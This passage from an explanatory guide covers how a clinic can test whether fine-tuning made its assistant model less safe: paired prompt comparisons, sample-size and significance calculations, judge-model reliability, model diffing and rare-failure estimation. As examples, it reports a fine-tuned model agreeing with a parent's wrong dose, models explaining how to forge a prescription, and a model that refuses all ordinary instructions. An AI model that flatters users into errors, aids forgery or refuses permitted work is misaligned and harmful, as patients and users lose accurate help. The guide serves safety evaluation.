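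After training, the clinic sends a set of test prompts to both models, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. None of these prompts should come from the dialogues, the reference prompts or the replay set, since the new model may have learned those individually. A reviewer then compares the two responses to each prompt.

| Prompt | Original model | New model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
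| A nurse asks for a child's ibuprofen dose | Hedges | Gives the dose in the clinic's guide | Wanted |
| A patient asks to move an appointment | Three polite sentences | One short sentence | Neutral |
| A father insists on a wrong dose | Corrects him | Agrees | Unwanted |
| A story requires a forged prescription | Explains how | Explains how | Shared fault |

The clinic should write the rules for these verdicts first and hide from the reviewer which model wrote each response. It should also count each model's failures separately, because the last row, which shows no difference, would otherwise be missing from the results.

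The test set needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Wang and colleagues trained a model to give the same refusal to every prompt. The model had a perfect score on harmful requests but also refused all 200 ordinary instructions.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it was fine-tuned from helps isolate the effect of fine-tuning, which ranking unrelated models can't do. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their originals. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

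### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the new model refuses all 300 harmful requests in the test. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 1%. The clinic can therefore rule out rates much above 1%, but a model that fails 0.5% of the time would still pass this test 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a model with no failures on $n$ independent prompts could still have a failure rate of up to $3/n$. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

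Showing that the new model fails more often than the original is a different calculation. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For rates of 1% and 3%, the number of prompts needed is 7.85 × 0.039/0.0004, or about 770.

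| Original's failure rate | New model's failure rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |

Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the comparison more sensitive. If the original fails on 3 of 300 prompts and the new model fails on 9 of a separate 300, the difference could easily be chance. With shared prompts, the clinic can use McNemar's exact test, which ignores prompts where both models fail or both succeed. If the new model fails on the original's 3 prompts and 6 others, all 6 changes are for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. If the two models fail on entirely different prompts, 9 changes are for the worse and 3 are for the better, and the probability is 15%.

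Finding no statistically significant rise in failures doesn't show that the model kept its behaviour. The clinic should decide in advance how large a rise it could tolerate, say one percentage point, and check that the whole confidence interval is below that limit. If, out of 770 prompts, only the new model fails on 4 and only the original fails on 2, the estimated rise is 0.26 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.9, so the new model would pass.

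These formulas assume independent prompts, and translations or rewordings of one question aren't independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a test with 250 maths questions, each in several languages. Accounting for the repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, as if the test had less than a third as many questions. Fifty questions about overdoses, each worded six ways, therefore give a less precise estimate than 300 separate questions would.

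Testing many kinds of behaviour makes false alarms more likely. If the clinic runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to show a change. The simplest correction is to run each test at the 0.5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends combining such a correction with pairing.

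The results also apply only to the model the clinic tested. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes over the data, the five versions fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. If the clinic retrains its model for any reason, it needs to repeat the tests.

### Who decides that a response is unsafe

Searching for refusal phrases takes the least compute but is the least reliable measure. When Wang and colleagues added 2,000 dialogue summaries to their 1,000 mismatched examples, the share of responses without a refusal phrase rose from 94% to 96%, but the judge's harm score fell from 2.47 to 1.90. This search can also miss harm. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), it labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe responses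 that a judge model caught.

Judge models agree with each other more on refusals than on advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models the same responses and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.90 on whether a response refused a request about violence, crime or similar harm. It was −0.04 on whether responses to requests for regulated advice and automated decisions were safe, even though the judges gave the same label 74% of the time. One judge called most of this advice unsafe because it came from a language model. The clinic should therefore ask its judge narrow questions, such as whether the response states a dose and whether that dose matches the guide.

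Safety judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than guessing. On some kinds of request, they nearly all agreed on the wrong label. This was an unusually hard test, because most of the prompts were attacks and another judge had already flagged every response. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a majority vote of five judges matched human judgments on 92.2% of a more ordinary sample.

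Fine-tuning can change a model's answers in ways that lead a safety judge to mislabel them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered harmful requests with single letters. The judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of those letters unsafe. They recommend also measuring perplexity, which is high when a response is improbable as ordinary text. Results also depended on the choice of prompts. A Llama model trained on school maths looked safer than its original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

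Even a good judge distorts low rates. If $s$ is the share of real failures it catches and $f$ is the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags, a true failure rate $\theta$ appears as

$$m = s\,\theta + f\,(1 - \theta)$$

which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives in an equivalent form. With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 3%, true rates of 1% and 3% appear as 3.9% and 5.6%. If the new model's terse style raises $f$ to 5% on its responses, a true rate of 1% appears as 5.9%, and the clinic would see a rise in failures that didn't happen.

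The clinic can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people label a sample of responses, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, and then solve for $\theta$. It should do this separately for each model. A clinician can also check every flagged response, since a 4% flag rate on 770 prompts means about 30 per model. The clinician should read some unflagged responses too, in case the judge misses a whole type of failure.

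People also find some responses hard to classify. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses, including an unusually large number on which judges disagreed. Even after resolving their own disagreements, they found only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful. The clinic should have two people label the same sample and report the unclear cases separately.

KL divergence can be computed without a judge, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it is most useful for choosing which responses the clinician should read first.

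### Changes that nobody thought to test for

A test for bad dosing advice won't reveal that the assistant has become rude. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected differences between models using only their text. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and had a third model describe how each pair of responses differed. They then grouped similar descriptions, summarised each group as a hypothesis and tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

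In a model trained to give risky financial advice, this method detected harmful advice, although the difference appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs. It also showed that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption never showed in the responses to those prompts. The clinic should use its own patients' questions alongside general ones, so that such habits have a chance to appear. Kempf and colleagues also compared token probabilities, but mostly found differences in formatting.

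If the clinic has both sets of weights, it can also compare the models' internal activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that features linked to misalignment were among those that changed most during harmful fine-tuning, even when the researchers looked only at prompts from the training data. But the researchers already knew which features mattered, while the clinic would have to interpret a long list of changed features without knowing this.

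Access to token probabilities also makes rare failures easier to measure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, exaggerate the difference between two models until a failure is common, measure it there and extrapolate back to the real rate. For the clinic, the exaggerated model would be

$$\ln p_\alpha = \ln p_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ln p_{\text{new}} - \ln p_0) + \text{constant}$$

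where the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of opening with "Sure" from 1% to 3% and left the other openings in proportion. Values of 1, 2 and 3 for $\alpha$ would raise it to 9%, 22% and 47%.

With about 1,000 labelled responses and a scan that needs no labels, the method could estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reichherzer and colleagues designed it for fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer, but the clinic would be using it where fine-tuning may make a failure more common. The method also estimates only the rate of a failure that the clinic has already defined, on prompts the clinic has already chosen.

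### Access and cost

A customer of a hosted service who sees only the model's text output can still run the most important checks. The last column assumes that the service offers fine-tuning and still runs the original model.

| Method or check | What it needs | Main extra cost | Through a text-only API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Control of the loss and the original's full token probabilities, in practice its weights | An extra forward pass per step, and a training run for each penalty strength | Only if the provider adds it |
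| Rewriting | Text from the original | One response per training example, plus checking | Yes |
| Replay | Text from the original | One response per replay prompt, plus longer training | Yes |
| Finding refusals in the dataset | Text from the original | One response per training prompt | Yes |
| Scoring staff replies under the original | Token probabilities for supplied text | One forward pass per dialogue | No |
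| Paired comparison | Text from both models | Two responses per prompt, plus judging | Yes |
| Search for unexpected differences | Text from both models | About 1,000 response pairs and many calls to a judge model | Yes |
| KL divergence | Token probabilities from both models | Passes through both models for each response | No |
| Estimating rare failures | Full token probabilities from both models | About 1,000 labelled responses, plus an unlabelled scan | No |
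| Comparing activations | Both sets of weights | Expert time to interpret the results | No |

Some services also return probabilities for the tokens they generate. These help only partly, because measuring divergence requires the original model's probabilities for text that the new model wrote. A customer who can't get those probabilities can sample several responses to each prompt and compare how often each model refuses, but must pay for thousands of responses to detect the rarest failures.
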